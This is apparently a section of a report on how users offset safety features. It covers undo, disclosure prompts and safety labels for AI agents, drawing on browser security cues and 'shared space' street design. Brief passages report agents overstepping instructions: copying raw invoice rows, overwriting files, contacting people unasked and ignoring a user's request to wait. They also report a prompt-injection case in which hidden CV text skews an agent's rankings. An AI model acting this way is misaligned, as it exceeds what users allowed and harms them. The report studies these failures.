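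Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, encourages users to rely on undo. Its *Checkpoints* page says users can let the agent move fast instead of reviewing each change, because mistakes then have almost no consequences. It recommends automatically approving both file edits and commands, and suggests letting the agent try risky changes and restoring if they fail. Cline takes a snapshot after every command, so its snapshots cover more than Claude Code's, but they still include only project files, and the page doesn't list what they can't restore. An automatically approved command could email a customer or change a live database. The advice may be reasonable for edits to local files, but it encourages offsetting when applied to commands in general.

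Public documents about agents rarely explain clearly how to recover from an agent's mistakes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from its mistakes. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and some systems may have recovery features that their developers did not describe.

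### From noticing a disclosure to acting on it

A disclosure changes behaviour only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Losses compound across these four steps. If 80% of the users who reached each step completed it, only 41% of all users would act on the disclosure.

Many users may miss a warning that an action can't be undone because they don't read permission requests carefully. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read these requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. But several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed already considered whether they could reverse an action, and one relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that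 prompts should show whether and how the user can roll an action back, but they did not test this.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that disclosure can change decisions about agents. It examines actions that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a standard approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

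Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It did not tell participants whether this broke their rules.

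| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half between the first prompt and the last, mostly because people were given more information. Stating the consequence accounted for eight percentage points of the drop, which could easily be chance with 20 people per prompt. The statement did seem to take less time to read than the log. It did not help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

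These results give some reason to expect that telling users what cannot be undone would make them more careful, because it too describes a consequence that the command doesn't state. But the participants had nothing of their own at stake, and they had good reason to keep reading because half of the requests were harmful. Even then, those who saw the fullest prompt approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

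*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of telling users what can be undone. Its interface, TaskVM, marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and shows what a rollback would and would not restore before the user starts one. In the study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs with both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. Trust was higher with TaskVM than with chat (5.54 against 4.36 out of 7), as was the sense of being able to recover from mistakes (5.56 against 4.63). Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, compared with two in the chat interface.

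Yet participants were no better at stepping in when something went wrong. By the end of the task, 51% of their scored interventions had succeeded with each interface. Higher trust could be a good sign, since TaskVM did offer better ways to recover. It could also mean that honest labels reassure people just as empty promises do. We can't tell which from this study, because the labels came with rollback, editable goals and several other features. Nor can we tell whether offsetting occurred, because Yang and colleagues chose the tasks. A proper test would give two groups the same agent and undo feature, tell only one group what undo cannot reverse, and record what each group chose to delegate.

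### Warnings that backfire later

An honest warning can make the person giving it seem more trustworthy. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) tested whether this trust eventually outweighs the warning's deterrent effect. In the first study, 71 smokers saw an advert for a new brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning, and could then order some. When delivery was due within a day, people who saw the warning ordered an average of 0.75 packs, compared with 3.00 for those who did not. When delivery was three months away, those who saw the warning ordered more, averaging 5.16 packs compared with 0.87.

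The second study put the delay between the advert and the decision. Women who saw an advert for an artificial sweetener and could buy it immediately ordered an average of 0.33 packages if the advert included a warning and 5.50 if it did not. Among those who got the offer two weeks later, women who had seen the warning ordered 2.92 and the others 0.80. Steinhart and colleagues think the details of a warning fade with distance in time, while the impression of a candid advertiser remains. In a follow-up, people who recalled the advert after some days were more likely to remember only the gist, such as having seen a warning. In another study, a warning in an advert for a hair-loss drug made no difference to trust in the advert at first but raised it two weeks later.

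These experiments were small, with about 18 people in each group. Several results barely reached statistical significance, and orders varied so much that a few large ones could have moved the averages. The warnings also appeared in adverts, whereas a prompt about a specific action does not advertise anything. Onboarding screens are more like the adverts because they often promote undo and mention its limits together. A month after setup, a user might remember that the developer was open about undo but forget that it does not cover email. No one has shown that this happens with agents, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on a single disclosure at setup.

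### When to disclose

Carmon, Steinhart and Trope (2013) advise in *Harvard Business Review* that, for a warning to work, it should be given or repeated shortly before the relevant event. For most agent actions, that means putting the warning in the approval prompt. A study of phone apps cited by Hossain and colleagues supports this advice, since few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown at installation.

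But an approval prompt can't warn people who have switched approval prompts off. They make their last decision when they turn on automatic approval or connect a new account, so the disclosure should appear next to those controls. Much of the offsetting is also likely to happen at that point, since a single setting can let hundreds of later actions go ahead without review.

Users need different information when they are about to undo something. Qoder, a coding agent, shows how many files and lines a rewind will change before the user confirms it. That could help prevent the loss of later work seen in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, although users cannot learn from a line count whose work they are about to erase.

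### A vague disclosure and a plain one

Suppose an agent is about to update a shared price list and email it to 340 customers. A developer could write:

> This action may have effects that cannot be undone. Checkpoints are on. Continue?

Or the developer could write:

> Update prices.xlsx and email it to 340 customers? You can't unsend the emails. You can restore the file's 10:42 version until 4 January, but that would erase any edits colleagues make after 10:42.

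The first version would be just as true of thousands of other actions, so users don't learn which effects of this one are permanent or how many people will receive the file. "Checkpoints are on" may even lead users to think that the checkpoint covers the emails.

The second version puts the irreversible effect straight after the question, where someone who skims is most likely to see it. It also treats the two effects separately. The emails make the whole action R4 under the reversibility classes, but the label "irreversible" alone would obscure that the user can still get the old file back. The deadline and the warning about colleagues' edits cover two ways a true statement about undo can become false. Users can also compare the number of customers with the number they meant to email, and anyone who meant to email 34 people has an obvious reason to refuse.

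The agent's software has to use its own records to tell users what can be undone. If those records don't show whether a backup exists, the prompt should state that this is unknown. Showing users a model's guess that undo will work would be worse than telling them nothing, because they might rely on it.

### What disclosure costs

The plain version is 20 words longer, which adds about five seconds at ordinary reading speed. The fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took 17 seconds longer than the shortest, and participants found it considerably more demanding. They also approved seven fewer of the 120 legitimate requests, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

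Whether full disclosure is worthwhile depends mostly on how often requests are harmful. Suppose users respond as they did in the study, and one request in 20 is harmful. For each additional harmful action they refuse, they also refuse about four legitimate ones and spend 18 more minutes reading. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, those figures rise to about 190 legitimate actions and 15 hours. The real burden would probably be greater, because few people would keep reading so carefully when harmful requests are so rare. Developers should therefore save full disclosure for actions whose irreversible effects could do serious damage.

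Disclosure might also put people off using the agent. In the advertising studies, warnings sharply reduced purchases when people decided immediately and expected the product soon. But Carmon and colleagues argue that leaving warnings out could also hurt sales by making a company look less credible, and participants in Yang and colleagues' study trusted the interface more when it had reversibility labels. None of these studies measured whether people adopt or abandon an agent. Some lost use would mean that the disclosure had worked, for example if a user learned that undo could not recall emails and decided to send the price list themselves.

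## Does removing signs of safety make users more careful?

Some developers may prefer to remove reassurance cues, such as a shield icon or a "protected" label, hoping that users will take fewer extra risks. Google removed three such cues from Chrome's address bar between 2018 and 2023. A large experiment found that removing one of them barely changed people's behavior. Removing a cue that people ignore therefore seems to do little harm, but there isn't much evidence that it makes anyone more careful.

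### What the padlock and the EV badge certified

The padlock in a browser's address bar meant that the connection used HTTPS, which encrypts data so that outsiders cannot read or alter it. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and the ordinary kind shows only that the applicant controls the web address. A criminal who registers paypa1.com, with a 1 in place of the last letter, can easily get one. The padlock on that site is accurate because the connection is encrypted, but the victim's password still goes to the criminal.

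For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the issuer also verifies that the applicant is a genuine legal entity with a physical existence, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). Browsers used to show the company's legal name beside the address (the "EV badge" in this section). The badge identified the site's owner but did not show that the owner was honest. It could also confuse people. The badge for the finance site Mint read "Intuit Inc.", and one researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified".

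Many people thought the padlock meant more than it did. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US. Of these, 74% thought the padlock meant the website was secure, and 51% thought it meant entering data was safe. Only 11% chose a secure connection as its only meaning.

Google later cited that 11% as the share who understood the icon precisely. This is a strict standard, since 70% knew that the padlock indicated a secure connection, but most of them thought it indicated other things too. Those extra beliefs could lead to offsetting, because they concern protection that users don't have.

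### How Chrome removed its signs of safety

The first cue Chrome removed was the word "Secure" beside the padlock. *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (Schechter, 2018) announced in May 2018 that Chrome would drop the word that September. From October, Chrome would show a red "not secure" warning when people entered data on pages without HTTPS. Google wanted to leave safe pages unmarked by default and warn people only when something was wrong.

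In September 2019, Chrome moved the EV badge to Page Info, a panel that opens when the user clicks the icon beside the address. Firefox made a similar change that October, and Safari had already dropped the company name in 2018, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*.

In September 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral "tune" icon of the kind often used for settings. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS by then, as did nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The padlock couldn't help users tell real sites from phishing sites because it appeared on almost every site of either kind.

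### The experiment on the EV badge

Before moving the EV badge, Google tested the effect of hiding it. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) describe the experiment in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. For two weeks in January 2019, they compared two randomly chosen groups, each 1% of the users of Chrome's stable version and each containing millions of copies of the browser. One group saw the badge as usual, while the other saw only a padlock on the same sites.

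People without the badge showed no measurable tendency to leave sites sooner, submit fewer forms or hesitate to enter card details, as they might have if people relied on it.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Badge shown | Badge removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all page visits that were to these sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
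| Page reloads, per visit | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Downloads started, per visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Forms submitted, per visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in saved card details that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page Info opened, per visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Time spent on pages did not differ. The researchers measured it in May because of a bug in the original data.

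The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects on some of these behaviours. For form submissions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37. If removing the badge discouraged people from submitting forms, it probably stopped fewer than one submission in 100.

People who saw the badge opened Page Info about 12 times as often, but they rarely did anything there. Total use of the panel's controls barely differed between the groups. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people clicked the large badge by accident or were curious about it.

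The researchers also looked at the 20 most visited EV sites. At one, people without the badge made 14.3 visits on average, compared with 18.6 for those with it, and this difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. People without the badge also made fewer visits to four other sites, but those differences were not significant after the correction. This could be a sign of caution at particular sites, but it's hard to tell because the figures don't account for how much each group browsed overall.

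The experiment also could not detect whether people used a throwaway password. The sites were genuine, and a missing badge might matter more when the address looks wrong too. Still, the researchers had expected that removing the badge would, at most, make people more cautious, and they found almost no sign that it did.

Surveys in the same paper suggest that redesigning these cues would not easily help. In two of them, 1,837 people in the US and UK saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC and rated how comfortable they would feel logging in. One survey changed the country code in the EV badge, for example to Russia's, and the other compared two Safari designs. Neither change significantly affected comfort, and no more than 8% of any group noticed an odd country code.

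In a third survey, 1,180 Americans saw a fake Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. Although six of the seven designs were meant to draw attention to the real domain, 85% of participants identified the site as Google. None of the designs made people significantly less comfortable. Those who felt comfortable mostly said that they trusted Google or that the page looked familiar, though a criminal can copy a familiar page.

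### Ignored cues and misread cues

The EV result concerns a badge that most people ignored, so removing it was unlikely to make them feel less safe. The padlock is different because some people relied on it, often for protection it did not offer.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues tested whether removing the browser's padlock icon makes people more careful by showing them a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who saw a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw the tune icon and 50% of those who saw no icon. In the group with no icon, 17% of those who mentioned the missing padlock said they would probably continue, compared with 61% of those who didn't mention it.

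This suggests that removing a cue people rely on can make them more cautious, at least at first. But the participants were only describing what they would do, just after being asked to judge the shop's security. The shop was also meant to be legitimate, so the extra caution would only have lost it customers. People probably found the missing padlock suspicious because they were used to seeing one on other sites. Once Chrome removed it from every site, its absence no longer set any site apart, so the effect may well have faded.

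The caution was also easy to reverse. About 78% of people who had noticed the missing padlock said they would continue after seeing the Page Info panel, which told them that the connection was secure. The panel would show the same message for a phishing site that used HTTPS. Removing the icon had not corrected the misunderstanding, and users could still reach the reassuring message with one click.

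A real phishing test gives only weak evidence that signs of HTTPS mislead people. In 2018, for *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent a fake security alert to 266 university IT staff. Of those who opened it, 72% followed the link if it began with "https" and 60% if it began with "http". On the fake site, 58.0% entered their login details with "https" and 55.6% with "http". Neither difference was statistically significant. People also decided whether to follow the link before they could have seen a padlock on the site, so only the difference in login rates is relevant to the padlock's effect.

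Google ran a field trial of the neutral icon before replacing the padlock. Google's Chromium Blog reports that people opened the site controls more often and didn't express confusion. In the survey, by contrast, fewer people clicked the tune icon for information about the shop (40%) than clicked the padlock (50%). The difference is another reason to be careful with survey answers, although people in the trial may have wanted the settings rather than reassurance. The most useful result would be whether people became less likely to give their passwords to phishing sites, but Google's post doesn't report it.

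### Better badges or more warnings?

Companies that sell certificates objected to the loss of the EV badge. Writing on behalf of one of them, Sectigo, Callan (2019) argued in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* that the badge carried useful information because almost no phishing sites had EV certificates. He said that if many users didn't understand the badge, browser makers should have improved it, because removing it also took it away from those who did.

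Callan has a point about the minority, since an average over millions of people could hide a few who check the badge every time they log in to their bank. Chromium also concedes in its explanation of the change that no single study proves the badge could never work. But the rarity of phishing sites with EV certificates is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals had little reason to get one if most victims never noticed it was missing.

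The argument became heated on Mozilla's mailing list after Thayer (2019) announced the change to Firefox in *Intent to Ship*. Jakob Bohm, who ran IT at a software company, complained that a policy of replacing signs of safety with warnings did not justify giving users no indication at all. He described a customer who follows a link in a fake email to an address much like their bank's. The customer sees a padlock in the browser but no sign that the site belongs to somebody else. Peter Gutmann replied that the badge worked this way in theory, but that a decade of experience had shown no benefit except to the companies selling certificates.

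Thompson and colleagues recommend interrupting people with warnings rather than relying on passive signs of safety. A sign of safety helps on a fake site only if the user notices that it is missing, while a warning appears on the fake site itself. They point to redesigned browser warnings that fewer people clicked through, though people can also get used to warnings.

Warnings have a weakness too, because the software has to detect the danger first. Callan notes that phishing filters are reactive, so some people get hurt before a filter recognises a new site. People can also take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. In the padlock survey, 6% of people mentioned the lack of a warning when judging the shop.

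### Safety labels on AI agents

A label such as "protected" or "guarded" on an AI agent could mislead people in the same way as the padlock. It might be true of one safeguard while users assume that it covers everything the agent does. *OSGuard* (2026) tested a computer-using agent on tasks altered so that it could reach its goal in a harmful way, for instance by overwriting a file. Without an automated check, the agent completed 37.8% of runs unsafely, and adding a check brought only a small improvement. A developer could truthfully call the agent with the check "guarded", but users would be wrong to rely on it much more than before.

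It's less clear how much such labels affect people. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they didn't. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring offsetting by asking people how much money they would hand over. The 520 participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Some had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with no assurance, a certificate, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

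The labels made no significant difference to trust or to the amount invested. On average, participants gave €51,673 to the AI with no assurance, €54,454 to the certified one and €56,020 to the proven one. An increase of around €12,000 for the proven AI would also be roughly consistent with the data, so the true effect could still be large enough to matter. The money was imaginary. The descriptions also included limits, such as that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly, so a bare "certified" badge might have had more effect.

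Participants did, however, feel that they understood the proven adviser better than the one with no assurance (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5), though few probably knew what the proof involved. In other settings, that feeling could lead people to check less.

With agents, a warning of danger may also reassure people. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had manipulated. In one task, hidden text in a CV distorted the agent's ranking of job candidates. Only 8.6% of participants who saw a single disclaimer at the start noticed anything questionable, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious.

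Interrupting people worked better, as the browser researchers would expect. But three quarters still missed the problem, and those who missed it often reported that their trust had increased, especially if they had seen the reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have treated the warning as proof that somebody was looking after them. The percentages are rough because the paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes. The study also had no group without a warning.

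The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. On a cover-letter task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. On a travel-booking task, which took more checking, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. A warning that doesn't help users find the problem may make them feel protected without making them much safer.

Passive warnings look even less promising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Banners that disclosed this tendency slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

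Developers can remove only some of the cues that reassure an agent's users. If they hide a shield icon, users will still see that undo works, and approval prompts may reassure them too. Removing cues is therefore most likely to help with labels that give users no extra control. It is less likely to help with safeguards people use every day, though some safeguards can work without users ever seeing them. Developers could test the effect of removing a label by copying Google's experiment, hiding the label from a random 1% of users and comparing how many irreversible actions each group delegates.

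### Who loses when a cue disappears

When a cue is removed, users who understood it lose a quick way to check something. Moving the information to another screen keeps it available, but few people look for it there. Without the EV badge, people opened Page Info on only about one visit in 5,000. An agent user who relies on an icon to confirm that backups are running could make a worse mistake if the icon disappears and the backups later stop. In this case, it makes more sense to replace a vague "protected" label with the time of the last backup and to warn the user when a backup fails.

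Some users also want more assurance. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 13 of 20 students who had tried a general-purpose agent asked for better security guarantees, and 15 wanted better previews of its actions. Previews would give users something to check, but they would mostly have to take a guarantee on trust.

If nobody can display a badge, honest vendors that have spent heavily on safeguards lose a way to show that their products are safer. The padlock survey suggests that an unfamiliar but legitimate business could lose some orders as a result, at least while customers still expect the cue.

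Vendors could publish test results instead. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measured how often agents refrained from contacting people when the user hadn't asked them to, in tasks designed to tempt them. An assistant called Fo refrained in 93% of runs, compared with 45% to 68% for three AI models without Fo's surrounding software. Fo still refrained in 91% of runs when its guardrails were removed and the rest of the software was kept, so buyers who saw a "guarded" label would have wrongly credited the guardrails for most of the difference. Fo also completed 91% of matching tasks in which it was supposed to make contact, slightly fewer than the 94% to 95% for the models alone. Buyers would learn far more from these figures than from a badge, if someone other than the vendor chose the tasks.

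## Can design make people careful by making them feel less safe?

Some street designers have removed not only signs of safety but also real protection, such as kerbs and traffic lights, so that drivers feel less safe and slow down. This approach is known as "shared space". Crashes fell at some of these places and rose at others, and where they fell, lower speeds or a new roundabout may explain the drop better than drivers' unease does. Pedestrians, especially blind and older people, also bore much of the burden. For AI agents, the precedent supports showing users real hazards, but not inventing danger to frighten them.

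### The reasoning behind shared space

In a shared space, designers remove some or all of the kerbs, signs, markings and signals that show where people should go and who goes first. Drivers can no longer assume the road is reserved for them, so they have to watch other people and negotiate with them.

Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer who became head of road safety in Friesland in 1978, first tried this in villages. *Shared Space* (Hamilton-Baillie, 2008) reports that speeds in the first village fell by over 40%, compared with about 10% for conventional measures such as road humps. Monderman himself did not publish the results of his schemes, according to *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design* (Edquist and Corben, 2012).

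Ben Hamilton-Baillie, the British urban designer who did most to promote the idea, compared it to an ice rink, where people avoid collisions by watching each other. The theory came from the geographer John Adams, who applied risk compensation in reverse, expecting people to take fewer risks when a place feels dangerous.

But people have to become careful enough to make up for the protection they have lost. Edquist and Corben doubt that drivers always do, because drivers are poor at estimating risk.

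### What happened in Drachten

The best-known shared space is the Laweiplein, a junction in the Dutch town of Drachten. Monderman replaced its traffic lights with a roundabout in a public square, with fountains, very few signs and informal "courtesy crossings" for pedestrians. Traffic grew from about 18,000 to 22,000 vehicles a day, yet the average delay fell from 50 seconds to between 15 and 30. Edquist and Corben give the crash figures:

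| Period | Injury crashes | Damage-only crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| 1998–2000 | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| 2001–2003 (reconstruction) | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 2004–2006 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Hamilton-Baillie writes that annual "injury rates" fell from 8.3 to 1, but these look more like figures for all crashes, most of which hurt nobody. Injury crashes already averaged just over one a year in the three years before the work began.

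The drop from 31 crashes to 4 is too large to be chance, but the drop in injury crashes, from four to none, could more easily be. If the junction had been equally dangerous in 1998–2000 and 2004–2006, all four injury crashes would still have happened in the earlier period about one time in 16.

It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from shared space. Crashes normally fall when a roundabout replaces traffic lights, as Gerlach and colleagues pointed out in a review that Edquist and Corben cite. Another junction in Drachten offers a better test, because it lost its signals and signs without gaining a roundabout. It had one injury crash in the four years before the change, three in the next four full years and six in the four after that. Most of them involved cyclists. These numbers are small too, but they don't suggest that uncertainty made the junction safer.

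### Why before-and-after figures can mislead

Councils often rebuild a road after a few years with many crashes. Some of those crashes were bad luck, so the next few years would probably have fewer even if nobody changed the road. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It may not explain much at the Laweiplein, where Edquist and Corben say crashes had not been especially frequent, but it could matter elsewhere.

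Crashes may also be falling across the whole area. On Kensington High Street in London, designers removed railings and many signs but kept the traffic lights. Annual crashes there fell by 48.6%, but the borough average also fell by 37.2% over the same period. Most evaluations of shared space have no such comparison.

A 2007 report by Quimby and Castle for the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), a British research organisation, reviewed several simplified streets. The results, as summarised by Edquist and Corben, were mixed. The Dutch village of Opeinde had 32 collisions, one of them fatal, in the five years before its redesign, and no injury crashes in the three years after. In the Danish town of Christiansfeld, crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell from about three a year to none. But a junction in Oosterwolde had eight damage-only crashes in the five years before its redesign,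 and eight more in the three years after, plus one that caused a serious injury. Hamilton-Baillie says the Oosterwolde scheme reduced serious accidents, but gives no source.

A Norwegian meta-analysis by Sørensen combined 24 sites and estimated that crashes fell by 17%, with a plausible range from a 40% fall to a 14% rise. Only six of the sites were true shared spaces, and their results differed too much to combine.

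No systematic review since 2020 seems to have settled the question for cars and pedestrians. The systematic review *Space sharing between pedestrians and micro-mobility vehicles* covers bicycles and scooters rather than cars. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, concludes in *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?* that nobody has yet established scientifically whether shared space is safer for pedestrians and cyclists than a traditional design.

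### Lower speed or more uncertainty?

Shared space is supposed to make drivers both slower and more alert. Lower speed would help even if they were no more alert. Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. An alert driver who reacts in one second needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A distracted driver who takes two seconds to react needs about 22 metres to stop from 30 km/h.

Many schemes lowered speeds in ways that had nothing to do with uncertainty. Makkinga, one of Monderman's villages, cut its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h during a redesign. At another junction in Drachten, the authorities made the same cut after removing the signals, because there had been more crashes than expected.

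The British government's 2011 guidance stated that removing the separation between cars and pedestrians tends to reduce speeds, drawing on a study of ten sites by the consultancy MVA. Moody and Melia object in *Shared space* that engineers may have been more willing to remove kerbs and crossings where traffic was already slow. MVA's analysis also did not account for narrower roads and bends, which can slow drivers on their own.

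Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating the two effects in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*. They filmed a street outside a kindergarten for one day before it became a shared space and one day after. After the change, cars leaving a nearby roundabout passed the kindergarten at about 26 km/h, down from more than 30. However, drivers inside the shared space were no more likely than before to let pedestrians and cyclists go first. Near a new raised crossing just beyond it, drivers did so 40.8% of the time, up from 15.6%, and speeds almost halved. Cars sped up at a sharp bend where removing the pavement had given them more room.

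Orsini and colleagues used a model to estimate that the risk of a crash had fallen by 53% overall, but the estimate relied on only eight serious near misses before the change and five after. The pandemic may also have affected traffic. Even so, the raised crossing seems to have done more to make drivers give way than the uncertainty did.

Other research also suggests that clear cues work. A working paper from ESRI, an Irish research institute, cites studies in which road markings, coloured surfaces and ramps made drivers more likely to give way. Narrow lanes and trees close to the road also seem to make city streets safer. In a 2009 review summarised in *B3. Street design and safety from collisions*, Ewing and Dumbaugh suggest that this is because they give drivers clear information about a safe speed. Monderman's explanation is almost the opposite, although both predict that drivers will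 slow down.

Uncertainty may also wear off. Edquist and Corben point out that people who know a railway crossing well are less likely to look for trains. Drivers could get used to a shared space in the same way. Hamilton-Baillie saw few signs of this at the Laweiplein, but he was writing only a few years after it opened.

### Who bears the cost

Drivers are supposed to feel uneasy in a shared space, but pedestrians can feel uneasy too, and they have no car to protect them. In early 2011, Moody and Melia studied Elwick Square in Ashford, an English town that had turned part of its ring road into a shared space. The square had won several national awards and carried about 11,000 vehicles a day.

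On video, 56% of the pedestrians who crossed the square went round its edge. When a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way first 72% of the time. Of those who crossed the main shared area, 24% ran. If crashes fall in a shared space, another reason may be that pedestrians keep out of the way.

Moody and Melia also interviewed 144 people. Of the 124 who compared the square with the old layout, 80% had felt safer before. Sharing the space with traffic worried 91% of women and 58% of men. Some people avoided the square altogether, and one parent would no longer let a child walk to school alone. Familiarity didn't seem to help much, since 83% of daily users wanted changes to the layout, compared with 56% of those who came less than once a week.

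Ashford is only one site, with heavy traffic and few places for pedestrians to shelter. Skvallertorget, a square in the Swedish city of Norrköping, seems to work better. Cars there average only 16 to 21 km/h, and 70% of pedestrians in a survey said they could now cross without stopping. But some older and blind people remained uneasy there too.

Blind people can't make eye contact with a driver, and many rely on the kerb to know where the pavement ends. Deaf people may not hear a car coming from behind, and older people may be too slow to get out of its way. Wheelchair users often prefer a flat surface, so removing kerbs can help them while endangering blind people. *Pedestrians with Disabilities and Town and City Streets* (Lawson, Eskyte and colleagues, 2022) found that disabled people's experiences challenge the claim that shared space improves safety and mobility for all.

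A street's crash figures may improve because it no longer serves blind and older people and they stop coming. Methorst's *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?* (2007) concluded that recorded safety had improved at all the prominent schemes it examined, but to the detriment of pedestrians and cyclists.

### Britain's pause

In July 2018, the British government asked local authorities to pause shared space schemes with a level surface while it reviewed its guidance. The request did not cover schemes that kept their kerbs. The government also temporarily withdrew the 2011 guidance, according to PJA's *Inclusive Transport Strategy* (2018).

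Pressure had been building for several years. *Creating better streets*, a review by the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), mentions a House of Lords debate in 2015 and a critical parliamentary committee report in 2017. The Knowledge Exchange Blog's *Of kerbs, crossings and conceits* (2018) reports that a High Court judgment had also suggested that shared space might conflict with public bodies' legal duty to consider equality. It is unclear whether the government has since lifted the pause or replaced the guidance.

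### Why the analogy with agents is weak

A driver entering a shared space can see the people they might hit, and slowing down helps with almost any hazard. If the driver goes too fast, somebody jumps back or glares at them within seconds.

An agent's user often sees only a command or a summary. The harm might be in a script they haven't opened or an inbox they can't see, and they may not discover it for weeks. Slowing down helps only if the extra time lets them find the problem. Someone reviewing a finished program can use that time to test it. But if the agent asks them to approve a command that runs a script, rereading the prompt won't show them which files the script deletes.

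Edquist and Corben report that drivers slow down when they can't see far ahead, but not enough to react in time if something emerges. There is no obvious reason to expect users of AI agents to compensate better for hazards they can't see.

Vague unease also gives users no guidance on what to check. An uneasy user might refuse more requests of every kind, as players in the command-approval game tended to do, or stop using the agent. No study appears to have tested whether deliberately making agents seem more dangerous leads users to supervise them better.

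### Real hazards and invented ones

The closest equivalent of removing kerbs would be to remove a safeguard, such as undo, so that users take more care. This is unlikely to reduce harm overall. If undo reverses 60% of the harm from each failure, users who lose it would need to have 60% fewer failures just to keep total harm the same. If it reverses 90%, they would need to have 90% fewer. Even the most favourable reading of the street evidence gives little reason to expect reductions that large.

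The precedent better supports designs that make a real hazard visible, as a narrow street does. Before an agent deletes files, its software could list them or run the deletion on a copy first, so that the user can check what would disappear. A coloured border could mark a live database, as long as it disappears when the agent switches to a test copy. In Summer Yue's case, the software could have shown how many more emails were at risk in her real inbox, and that it would not enforce her instruction to wait.

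Inventing danger is different because it misleads users about what they gain by being careful, so they can't decide whether the extra care is worth their time. Suppose an agent is working in a sandbox on a disposable copy of a project, and the developer makes it display "This command could destroy your data" to keep the user alert. The user may spend ten minutes checking a harmless command, or refuse it and lose useful work.

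A false warning reaches every user, and those who were already careful may waste the most time on it. Users who discover the lie also have good reason to doubt the next warning, which may be true. A developer might argue that a small lie is justified if it prevents a serious loss, particularly one that would fall on somebody else, but honest warnings about the same losses avoid both problems.

Shared space is not a precedent for this kind of deception either. The pedestrians in the road are real, and Hamilton-Baillie defends the approach by saying it treats drivers as "intelligent citizens".

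Some designs exaggerate a risk without stating anything false, such as a huge red banner over a true but trivial warning. A reasonable test is whether users who knew everything the developer knows would think the warning matched the danger. By that standard, an alarming display is fine before an agent wipes a company's only customer database, but not before it deletes a temporary file.

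## How many warnings can people take before they stop reading?

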